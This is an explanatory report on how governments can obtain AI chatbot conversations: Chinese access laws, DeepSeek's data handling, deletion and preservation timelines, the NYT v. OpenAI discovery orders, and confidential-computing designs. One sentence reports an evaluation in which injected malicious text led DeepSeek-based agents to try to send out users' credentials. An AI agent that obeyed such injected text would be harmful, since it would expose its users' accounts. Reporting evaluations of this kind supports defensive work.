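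Customer-held encryption keys protect stored files and old chats well, because the host can hand over only encrypted text. They protect a conversation in progress much less, because the model needs readable text. Protecting live conversations requires special hardware that keeps the host from reading the text while the model uses it.

Moving to a European host also doesn't prevent spying. FISA mainly regulates surveillance inside the United States, and US agencies have more freedom to hack or tap systems abroad, without going to the surveillance court. Breaking into a well-run server in Vienna is much harder than sending a directive to a company in California, so the move probably still protects most people, though perhaps not the trade official, whose chats could be worth the effort.

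## What can the Chinese state obtain from an AI provider?

Chinese police and intelligence agencies can obtain almost any conversation that an AI company stores in China if they connect it to a crime or national security. No judge has to approve the demand, and the company has no realistic way to fight it in court. Outsiders know much less about how often agencies use these powers to get chatbot logs.

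Several laws overlap, so an agency can often choose which one to use. "State security" here means the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and its local offices.

| Law | Who can ask | Approval needed | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence | None specified for a request for help; internal approval to read or take files (Article 16) | A warning, up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
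| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | None specified | Up to 500,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | "Strict" approval under other state rules | Up to 500,000 yuan |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Articles 26 and 32 | State security | The head of a state security office at city level or above, for access to data | The same fines as under the Data Security Law |

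A fifth law, the Personal Information Protection Law, sets some limits on how agencies handle data but gives them no new power to demand it.

### What each law allows

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 has the widest wording. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. Under Article 14, as China Justice Observer summarises it, an intelligence agency "may require any relevant department, organization or citizen" to help. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can also mean "request", and some English translations use that instead. Neither article mentions data. A provider that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers can file a complaint under Article 27, but the law doesn't provide for a court to review the request first.

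The Cybersecurity Law is more specific about what companies must keep. Its amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendments also changed the numbering, so older commentary cites different articles. Three duties in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, are relevant to chatbots:

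- **Article 23** requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. These are technical records of how the network ran and of security incidents. The article doesn't require a company to keep the text of every chat.
- **Article 26** requires users to give their real identity for internet access, phone lines, messaging and publishing services. A simple chatbot may not be on that list, but a Chinese user who signs up with a mobile number is easy to identify anyway, because the phone company has already checked who they are.
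- **Article 30** requires companies to give police and state security "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crimes. The law doesn't define technical support.

Article 70 sets the fines for refusing this support. According to *ネットワーク安全法* (2025), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, authorities first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it at least 50,000 yuan and up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan each.

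The Data Security Law of 2021 provides a clearer basis for demanding stored chats, because Article 35 expressly covers obtaining data. It requires police and state security agencies to complete "strict approval procedures" but leaves the details to other rules. The approval isn't especially strict in ordinary criminal cases, where the Ministry of Public Security's 2019 evidence rules let the head of the police unit handling the case approve a demand for electronic data.

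Article 36 bars companies in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' permission. DeepSeek, for example, would need that permission to lawfully send a suspect's chats from China to the FBI. Judging by the fines, the government worries more about these disclosures than about companies refusing its own agencies. A company can be fined 5 million yuan for giving data to a foreign agency if the consequences are serious, compared with 500,000 yuan for refusing a Chinese one.

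The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. Under Article 34, an agency must act within its legal powers and collect no more than it needs. Article 35 requires the agency to tell the person whose data it collects, unless another law requires secrecy or notice would impede its work. In a criminal or intelligence investigation, one of those exceptions will nearly always apply. The company doesn't need the user's consent to comply, because Article 13 lets it process personal data to meet a legal duty. Article 41 repeats the ban on unapproved disclosure to foreign authorities.

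The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, gives China's state security officers their most direct legal means of obtaining chat logs. Article 26 lets them read or collect documents and data with approval from the head of their own office, which must be at city level or above. They may not go beyond what the task requires. Under Article 32, people and organisations may not refuse officers who are gathering evidence of espionage. China Justice Observer's summary of the 2014 version includes the same rule. Article 41 specifically requires internet companies to help.

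The law's definition of espionage is broad enough to cover many ordinary conversations. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists stealing or illegally providing state secrets or any other document or data related to national security. A consultant who asks a chatbot to summarise figures on China's chip factories could plausibly attract an investigation.

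### Can a company refuse?

A company can ask to see the officers' identification and paperwork, and it can argue that a demand is too broad. If it is fined, it can ask for an administrative review and then sue. None of the five laws gives the company a procedure for asking a court to cancel a demand before it hands over the data. Chinese courts also don't accept administrative lawsuits over the steps police take in a criminal investigation.

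The fines alone wouldn't deter a large AI company, but providers depend on the government in other ways. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, licenses AI services for the domestic market and can order a company to withdraw a product (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). It doesn't need a court order. A company that won disputes with the police over paperwork could have its next model delayed. Executives also risk detention under the National Intelligence Law.

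### The argument over Article 7

Foreign governments often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as a reason to avoid Chinese technology. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* interprets the law broadly, saying that citizens "have a duty to cooperate with state intelligence and security agencies". Under this interpretation, the article obliges any Chinese company to hand over whatever an agency wants. It applies to all organisations and citizens and has no exception for data about foreigners or data stored abroad.

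The narrower reading relies on the words "in accordance with law". Article 7 is a general provision of the law and sets out no procedure for demanding anything. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. On this view, an agency needs a specific power from another law, such as Article 35 of the Data Security Law. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, made similar arguments to US regulators in 2018, saying that Chinese law couldn't force it to spy on customers.

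Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that even if the Huawei lawyers had read the statute correctly, the company would have no independent court in which to enforce its limits against the government. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, has argued that foreign critics make too much of Article 7. Other statutes already require cooperation, and the Communist Party's influence over companies doesn't depend on Article 7. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law, for example, puts cybersecurity work under the party's leadership, and Chinese company law requires firms to support party organisations within them.

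For chats stored in China, the dispute over the National Intelligence Law makes little practical difference. Even without that law, state security could use the Counter-Espionage Law to get the same chats, and the company would be just as poorly placed to resist.

The dispute over how to read Article 7 matters more for data outside China. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a Chinese engineer at a Californian AI company to copy a user's chats. China's data laws would be hard to apply, because the company and its servers are American. The engineer would have a legal duty to help only under a broad reading of Article 7. Under either reading, though, the officer's main leverage would probably be the engineer's family or property in China. This risk is a reason to limit which employees can read chats, but it does not justify suspecting everyone with a Chinese passport.

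### What the AI rules add

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They protect users from companies quite well. Under Article 11, a provider may not collect personal information it doesn't need, unlawfully keep prompts that could identify a user, or unlawfully give prompts and usage records to anyone else. It must also respond when users ask to see or delete their data.

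Because of the word "unlawfully", all the powers described above still apply. Two other articles increase what the state can learn. If a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activities, Article 14 requires it to warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply necessary technical and data support.

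Under Article 14, the authorities may receive a conversation they never asked for. OpenAI can usually choose whether to report a user, but a Chinese provider has a duty to do so. The duty also covers political speech. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits people from using networks to incite "subversion of state power", damage national unity or spread false information that disrupts social order. A user who asks for help writing a leaflet against the party could therefore be reported.

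Companies have a strong financial reason to stop, record and report prohibited information. Under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, those that fail to do so can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, twenty times the maximum fine for refusing to help the police, and the authorities can close their apps. Article 49, which creates this duty, mainly covers what users publish, so it fits private chats less well than Article 14 of the AI measures does. A cautious company may still not want to risk assuming that Article 49 doesn't cover private chats.

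China also has new rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, question answering, work assistants or education. The law firm thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China.

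These companion services are likely to hold some of the most intimate logs. Providers must encrypt conversations and let users copy or delete their chat history. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. But they must also keep network logs and collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows signs of planning suicide, the provider must step in and call that contact.

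Under Article 16, a provider may share conversations with a third party only if the user clearly agrees or a law provides for it. Unlike the exception for training, this one doesn't mention administrative regulations, which the government can issue without the legislature. So a ministry shouldn't be able to gain new access to these chats just by writing a regulation. The protection is limited, because the Data Security Law and Counter-Espionage Law are both statutes and can fall within the exception. Under Article 29, providers must also support lawful inspections by several authorities, including the Ministry of Public Security.

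China has also issued new rules on AI agents. Its earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on agents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The access laws don't distinguish between a chat and an agent trace, so police can demand either if the company has it.

A draft cybercrime law, which the government published for comment in January (NPC Observer, *网络犯罪防治法*, 2026), would give internet companies further duties. It would put the Ministry of Public Security in charge of preventing cybercrime, require internet providers to help, and hold foreign companies liable if they serve users in China and break the law's rules.

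### Do Chinese agencies actually ask for chats?

The laws show what agencies could obtain, but not what they have obtained. DeepSeek, China's best-known chatbot company abroad, hasn't been transparent about possible access under national security laws, according to Christakis in *DeepSeek and the China data question*. Without figures like OpenAI's, outsiders can't tell even roughly how many conversations agencies request from it each year. Companies also have little freedom to discuss individual cases, because the National Intelligence Law's duty of secrecy works like a permanent gag order.

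Police can also punish people for using AI even if they get nothing from the AI company. In 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man they accused of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a train crash. They traced him through the accounts that had posted the stories.

An investigation in September 2026 shows how easily the Chinese authorities can question a provider. On 10 September, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of secretly sending requests to Claude and collecting the answers to improve their own models. Some of these requests came from the companies' real users, who didn't know their questions were going to an American company. ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) reported that these users' questions included information about military facilities.

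The CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another chatbot maker, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* and Stan's summary of it. By 22 September it had not decided on any penalty. It is unclear from the reports whether the CAC took copies of users' chats. It would be hard to investigate which conversations leaked without reading some of them, but the companies might have described the leak or supplied statistics instead.

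The leak may have exposed the same user questions to two governments. According to Stan, Anthropic counted about 23 million exchanges with Moonshot and more than 12.1 million with DeepSeek, though not all came from real users. A Chinese agency could ask Moonshot for a forwarded question, and a US agency could ask Anthropic for its copy. Anthropic's copy would be harder to connect to a person because Moonshot spread its requests across thousands of fraudulent accounts, but a question about a particular military site might still reveal a good deal about who asked it. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities "where appropriate", so a government may not need to ask.

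### A DeepSeek user in Berlin

Suppose a Chinese student in Berlin uses DeepSeek's website to draft a speech for a vigil about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Her conversation goes straight to China. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) collects, processes and stores personal data there, and Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence is the company in charge. The data includes her account details, what she types, her IP address, device identifiers and location. It also includes files, photos and voice recordings if she uses those features, according to Begeek's *DeepSeek : faut-il s'inquiéter pour la confidentialité de ses données ?* (2026).

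DeepSeek keeps users' text for as long as they have an account. They can delete their chat history, but the policy sets no deadline for erasing it from the company's systems. In the policy, DeepSeek also tells users not to enter sensitive information. Its examples include health, religious beliefs and immigration status, but not political opinions.

Now suppose state security officers in Hangzhou hear about the vigil and suspect that a foreign organisation is behind it. They could proceed like this:

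1. The head of their office approves a demand under Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law. No court or prosecutor takes part.
2. The officers give DeepSeek her email address. If they don't know it, they could ask the company to search for a phrase from the speech. Whether DeepSeek has a tool for such a search isn't public.
3. DeepSeek hands over the chats. Its policy allows it to share data with public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary.
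4. Nobody tells the student, because notice would interfere with the investigation.

The German authorities have no role at any stage. China's reporting duty for chatbots probably wouldn't apply to her, since it covers services to the public in mainland China. If she were a student in Shanghai, DeepSeek might have to report the conversation before anyone asked for it.

DeepSeek's policy could also allow disclosure without an order. For European users, it lists sharing data with "regulators or other government entities" among the company's legitimate interests. A US company could include a similar clause, but a European user would generally have a better chance of discovering and challenging its disclosures.

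DeepSeek may also have exposed some login data to China Mobile, a state-owned company. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had found hidden code on DeepSeek's login page that connected to China Mobile's computers and could send them some login information. The finding doesn't prove that the code sent any, and it is weak evidence of spying because many Chinese services check users' identities through phone companies.

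### What regulators did about DeepSeek

Italy acted first, in January 2025, when its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that EU law didn't apply to it. Within 72 hours, the authority banned it from processing Italians' data, and according to Christakis the ban was still in force a year later.

South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek. Its regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, including prompts that went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek admitted failings and suspended new downloads. It stopped the transfers to Volcano, let users opt out of training, and resumed downloads within ten weeks. These changes reduced the number of Chinese companies that held Korean prompts, but DeepSeek still stored data in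 China, where it remained subject to the access laws.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner argued that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring data to China for storage. She said that Chinese authorities have broad access to such data and that the EU hasn't recognised China's level of data protection as adequate. She reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, but both companies declined to remove it.

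Christakis thinks the commissioner chose the wrong legal argument. The GDPR's transfer rules apply when one organisation sends personal data to another outside the EU, but DeepSeek has no European office that sends data to China. Users give it their data directly. European regulators' own guidelines give a very similar situation as an example of what is *not* a transfer, so his objection seems right for the main flow of chats. DeepSeek must still keep Europeans' data secure under Article 32 of the GDPR, and a regulator could argue that this is impossible if Chinese agencies can demand the data. That argument would be harder to rebut, but DeepSeek could still ignore a European fine more easily than an order from authorities in Hangzhou.

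The bans had limited effect. DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% while regulators were putting the most pressure on it. Governments have had more success controlling their own staff. In October 2026, Begeek reported that US civilian agencies had to remove DeepSeek, a rule that doesn't affect private users.

### The same model on someone else's computer

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download and run them, so a user who knows only that a chatbot runs a DeepSeek model knows little about which government can demand records of their chats.

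| How someone uses a DeepSeek model | Who may hold the chat | Where an authority would go first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, under Chinese law |
| Another company's app that sends prompts to DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek and the app's maker | Either company, under its own country's law |
| A US or European host that runs the weights itself | The host | The host, under US or European law |
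| The user's own machine | The user | The user or the device |

The second arrangement is the easiest to overlook. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who reach its models through other companies' apps, and it leaves those companies to explain what happens to the data. Someone could use an app from a Munich start-up without realising that their prompts go to China.

With the last two arrangements, DeepSeek never receives the conversation, so a Chinese agency can't get it from the company. The weights can still create other privacy risks. In a 2025 evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Christakis describes, malicious text led agents based on one DeepSeek model to try to send out users' login credentials in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the US models tested. A European company that moves its agents from DeepSeek's servers to its own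 therefore still has to protect them from such attacks.

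## Does deletion put a conversation out of reach?

Deleting a conversation usually puts it out of reach after about a month, unless someone has told the company to keep it. A provider can't hand over a record it has actually erased, whatever the law allows. But every provider makes exceptions to its deletion promises, and in 2025 a US court suspended OpenAI's promises for four and a half months.

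### What survives deletion

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI has up to 30 days to erase it from its systems. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats longer for "legal or security reasons". This exception is broad because OpenAI decides what counts as a security reason. Deleting a chat also does not delete saved memories, library files or any copies that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

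Google takes longer to delete chats. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compared the policies of four providers as of September 2025. Google took up to two months to delete a Gemini chat and could keep encrypted backups for up to six months. Google would still have any chat in those backups, though finding one person's chat might be laborious.

Users can also extend retention by accident. If someone rates one of Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic can keep the related conversation for five years, down from ten when Mireshghallah and Li checked. But in September 2025, Anthropic raised its retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who didn't opt out of training.

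Users don't have to remember to delete a temporary chat. But ChatGPT can keep one for 30 days, so it is about as exposed as an ordinary chat that the user deletes immediately.

Providers also delete chats automatically after a fixed period, but they keep flagged and human-reviewed chats longer, even if the user deletes them. The exception for flagged chats probably matters most to investigators, because a chat about planning a crime is much more likely to be flagged than an ordinary one.

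Zero data retention goes furthest, but it is mainly available to businesses and has the exceptions described earlier, such as stored classifier results and Anthropic's strongest models. It also binds only the AI company. A therapy app could buy zero data retention from OpenAI and still keep every conversation in its own database, where police could request the records.

### A race against the purge date

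Whether investigators can get a deleted chat depends on three dates: the day the provider purges it (*P*), the day a preservation request arrives (*F*, for freeze) and the day a valid order for the content arrives (*O*). Under OpenAI's US policy, investigators can get the chat if either of these is true:

- *O* comes before *P*.
- *F* comes before *P*, and *O* comes no more than 180 days after *F*.

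The 180 days are the 90 for which OpenAI will preserve data on request, plus one extension of 90.

Suppose a user deletes a chat on day 1, and OpenAI is due to purge it by day 31. Investigators send a preservation request on day 20, so OpenAI keeps the chat until day 110, or until day 200 if they ask for the extension in time. The investigators get the extension and serve a warrant on day 170, and OpenAI hands over a chat that it would otherwise have erased 139 days earlier.

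The table changes one detail at a time. It assumes that the provider purges on the last permitted day and has no other copy.

| What changes | Purge due | What investigators get on day 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 31 | The chat |
| They never send a preservation request | Day 31 | Nothing |
| They send it on day 35 | Day 31 | Nothing |
| They forget to ask for the extension | Day 31 | Nothing, because the freeze ended on day 110 |
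| They use an EU preservation order, which lasts 60 days plus 30 | Day 31 | Nothing, unless they demanded the chat by day 110 |
| The provider purges after 7 days | Day 8 | Nothing |
| It was a 72-hour temporary chat | Day 4 | Nothing |
| The provider flagged the chat and keeps it for two years | About day 731 | The chat, even without a preservation request |
| The user never deleted it | None | The chat, even without a preservation request |

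Shorter retention also reduces how much a successful request can yield. Someone who has ten temporary chats a day has about 300 on file at any time with a provider that keeps them for 30 days, but only about 30 with one that keeps them for 72 hours. Someone who has saved ten chats a day for three years has nearly 11,000.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* says preservation requests quietly defeat the delete button. They do so only if they arrive before the conversation is erased, but investigators can send them quickly because they don't need a judge's approval. The user probably won't know about the request, since OpenAI says only that it "may" give notice when circumstances warrant.

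Chats are much harder to preserve when investigators don't know whose account holds them. In the Homeland Security case, the agents had prompts and answers but not the user's name. If the suspect had deleted those chats more than a month before the warrant arrived, OpenAI might no longer have had the records needed to identify the account.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT logs to show how often it reproduced their work, and they objected that OpenAI was still deleting some of them. In January 2025, the court refused to make OpenAI keep all the logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, it asked instead whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

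On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep any output logs that were due for deletion and store them separately. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most API customers. If someone on one of those plans deleted a chat in June, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI had to keep it.

Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve.

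OpenAI said it kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. That protects users from curious employees, but not necessarily from the police, because complying with a warrant is also a legal obligation. Criminal investigators may therefore be able to obtain a copy that a company keeps for a copyright case.

The two sides agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI could go back to deleting new chats, with two qualifications:

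- It had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- It had to go on saving chats from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains, mostly those of small news sites, wherever the users were.

OpenAI says the stored data runs from April to September 2025. It probably includes April because chats that users deleted late that month had not yet been purged when the May order was issued. The stipulation gives no date for erasing this data, so an American who deleted a chat that summer can't assume it is gone.

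### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

The plaintiffs also wanted to read users' chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and then accepted a sample of 20 million, while reserving the right to ask for more.

In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court thought a complete analysis also needed the seemingly irrelevant chats. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on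 5 January 2026.

The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Users who had deleted a conversation had therefore kept it from the newspapers' lawyers. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that OpenAI had to replace over a million of the conversations selected for the sample because it had deleted them. The plaintiffs regard this as destruction of evidence, but it also kept those users' chats out of the sample.

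It worked less well for the next group. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Together with the first sample, the sets contain as many as 108 million conversations, or fewer if they overlap.

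OpenAI had created the larger set for its own tests. According to the News Plaintiffs' account of an OpenAI witness's testimony, the company had collected the 78 million conversations and removed identifying details by June 2023. When a user deleted one of those chats in 2024, the test copy probably survived even if OpenAI deleted the original as promised, because the company no longer had an easy way to link the copy to the user's account.

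### How much did removing names help?

OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the 20 million conversations before the plaintiffs saw them. It used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). Wang told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less, and the company supplied a new version on 22 January 2026. The plaintiffs say it still hid some of their own names and web domains, which made the logs harder to search.

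Redacting logs heavily enough to protect users can make them useless as evidence, but lighter redaction leaves in details that could identify someone. A critical commentary, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, argues that people can trace almost any large "anonymized" dataset back to individuals with a little work. Chat logs seem especially vulnerable, because a user who mentions an unusual illness, a small employer and a divorce may be recognisable without a name. Here the access rules probably protect users more than the redactions do. OpenAI says it designed the rules to stop the plaintiffs copying or printing irrelevant material, and the newspapers' lawyers have little reason to work out who the users are.

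### Could any court do this?

The New York Times case is a civil suit in which OpenAI is a defendant. Companies facing a lawsuit in the US must keep relevant evidence even before a judge orders it, which gave Judge Wang a reason to interfere with OpenAI's deletion schedule. Police investigating one ChatGPT user don't have that reason, and a request to preserve that user's account wouldn't stop OpenAI from deleting everyone else's chats.

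Still, the case shows that a court with power over the provider can override its retention promise, even if nearly all the people affected have no part in the dispute. OpenAI's terms already allowed for this, because they promise deletion within 30 days unless the law requires OpenAI to keep the data. Users' chats with another provider have also become evidence. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different lawsuit.

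The order may not have stopped the deletions. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI considered how to comply, decided it would be hard, and kept deleting chats. OpenAI denies obstructing the case and says it spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The plaintiffs' sanctions motion appears to be still pending. If they are right, OpenAI deleted some of the chats it told users it had to keep.

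The same dispute partly answers Stanford CIS's question about how far back OpenAI can search for a prompt. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI keeps logs in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting or compressing them. In May 2025, an OpenAI witness declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, but the plaintiffs say his later testimony contradicted this. If the plaintiffs are right about the tables, a reverse-prompt search would be easiest in the first month, when a deleted chat may still exist.

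### What a retention limit can guarantee

A short retention limit, if the provider keeps to it, leaves investigators little past data. This protects users even where the law is weak, since neither a US judge nor a Chinese security officer can obtain a chat that no longer exists. It works best against investigations that start late. It helps much less when the police already suspect someone, because they can have the account's data preserved before it is deleted.

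A limit can't guarantee what will happen to tomorrow's chats. The May 2025 order applied to conversations that people hadn't yet had, and users knew about it only because the case was public and OpenAI objected loudly. A provider under a gag order couldn't have warned them. (Whether a government can make a provider start recording what it doesn't currently store is a separate legal question.)

Users also can't verify that a provider has deleted anything. An empty chat history shows only that the app no longer displays the conversations. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company that lies about deletion, but somebody has to discover the lie first, which is difficult even with a court's help. The News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their attempts to find out what OpenAI had and could search. In May 2026, after they had spent months asking the court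 for the set of 78 million conversations, OpenAI told them it had been on a computer open to their inspection since April 2025.

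## What does confidential computing guarantee?

Confidential computing can leave a provider with almost none of a user's conversations to hand over. The model runs in a part of the provider's server that the provider's own staff can't look into, and the software there discards the text after answering. Users can't check whether a company has deleted a chat, but with confidential computing their device can check which software it is talking to before it sends anything. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls this a shift from "promise-based to constraint-based" privacy. But researchers have used cheap equipment to break the security of the chips this protection depends on, and it doesn't cover anything the model sends to an outside service.

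### One question, from phone to chip

Suppose the person with chest pain asks about it in Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta AI in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. When Meta announced the mode on 13 May 2026, it said that nobody, including Meta itself, would be able to see the conversations, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the underlying system, Private Processing, in detail.

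The model runs in a **trusted execution environment**, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Meta uses a virtual machine (a software computer inside a real one) on an AMD processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it generates and never gives to the surrounding operating system, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), so the virtual machine opens an encrypted channel to an Nvidia GPU. The GPU locks the debugging connections that someone could otherwise use to look inside it.

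Each AMD processor also contains a unique secret, from which it derives a signing key. The chip can use this key for **remote attestation**, in which it sends a distant user a signed statement of which software it is running. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the purpose of attestation is to let users verify that their workload is running unmodified in a genuine protected environment.

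The question about chest pain then goes through these steps:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay run by the network company Fastly. Fastly knows the phone's IP address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address.
3. Meta's routing software picks a server without knowing who is asking. The server's processor signs an attestation that covers a fingerprint of the software, a random number the phone has just supplied, and the server's public key for this connection.
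4. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which the app contains. It also checks that another network company, Cloudflare, has logged this version of the software and that Meta hasn't revoked it. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
5. The phone encrypts the question so that only the protected virtual machine can read it. The model writes an answer there, and the virtual machine encrypts it for the phone.
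6. The server keeps no copy. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again.

The random number in step 3 stops someone from replaying an old attestation. The log in step 4 stops Meta from secretly running a special version of the software for one user, because the phone rejects any version that Cloudflare hasn't logged.

### Which demands does this defeat?

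| Demand | What defeats it | What an authority might still get |
|---|---|---|
| A warrant for past chats | The server kept no copy | Account records, and any text on the user's phone |
| An order to copy future chats as they happen | Isolated memory, and keys that stay in the chip | Encrypted data, with its size and timing |
| A reverse-prompt warrant | No stored prompts to search | Web searches that the model sent out |
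| An order to monitor one named user | The relay and anonymous credentials, which hide whose request a server is handling | An IP address, for some features |
| An order to run software that copies chats | Attestation and the log, which would expose the new version | Chats, if nobody examines the new version |

For past chats, deletion matters more than encryption. If the protected machine saved conversations to a disk, an authority could have them preserved while it looked for a way to get the key. Here the system deletes them at the end of the session, so a preservation request will nearly always arrive too late. International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* similarly says that the design limits what Meta "can hand over later".

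The relay offers weaker protection than the encryption. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that NCC Group, one of Meta's outside auditors, found that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not colluding. A court could also break that anonymity by ordering both companies to hand over any connection records they keep and matching the times. This would show when a particular person used Meta AI, but not what they asked.

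Even without the relay's help, Meta knows who has a WhatsApp account. For some features, the phone connects directly to a server once the system has picked one, which may show Meta the user's IP address. Users also give up the protection when they report a conversation, because reporting sends it to Meta for review.

The user's phone remains an easy place to look for records of AI chats. Incognito chats disappear when the user leaves them, but WhatsApp lets people turn on a report of what their phone sent to Private Processing. The report, which is off by default, can include the messages and the answers, and users can save it on the device. Someone who turns it on to check Meta's privacy claims creates a record that police could find if they searched the phone.

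### How the deployed systems differ

Apple was the first large company to build a system like this for consumers. It announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. According to a passage quoted in Gruber (2024), Apple left out the remote access tools that engineers normally use to fix servers, because anyone with those tools might be able to read the data. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every version it runs, which Willison (2024) considered one of the most impressive parts of the design.

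Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's cloud, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. A government demand to Google alone therefore shouldn't yield readable chats, even though Google owns the building and the machines. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer preview period.

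Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, requires users to trust the company more. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD-protected machines at the front and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, behind them. The user's device verifies the front server, but for the machines behind it, the device relies on Google's servers to check each other, using a key store and reference values that Google controls. At launch, outside experts couldn't yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to let them.

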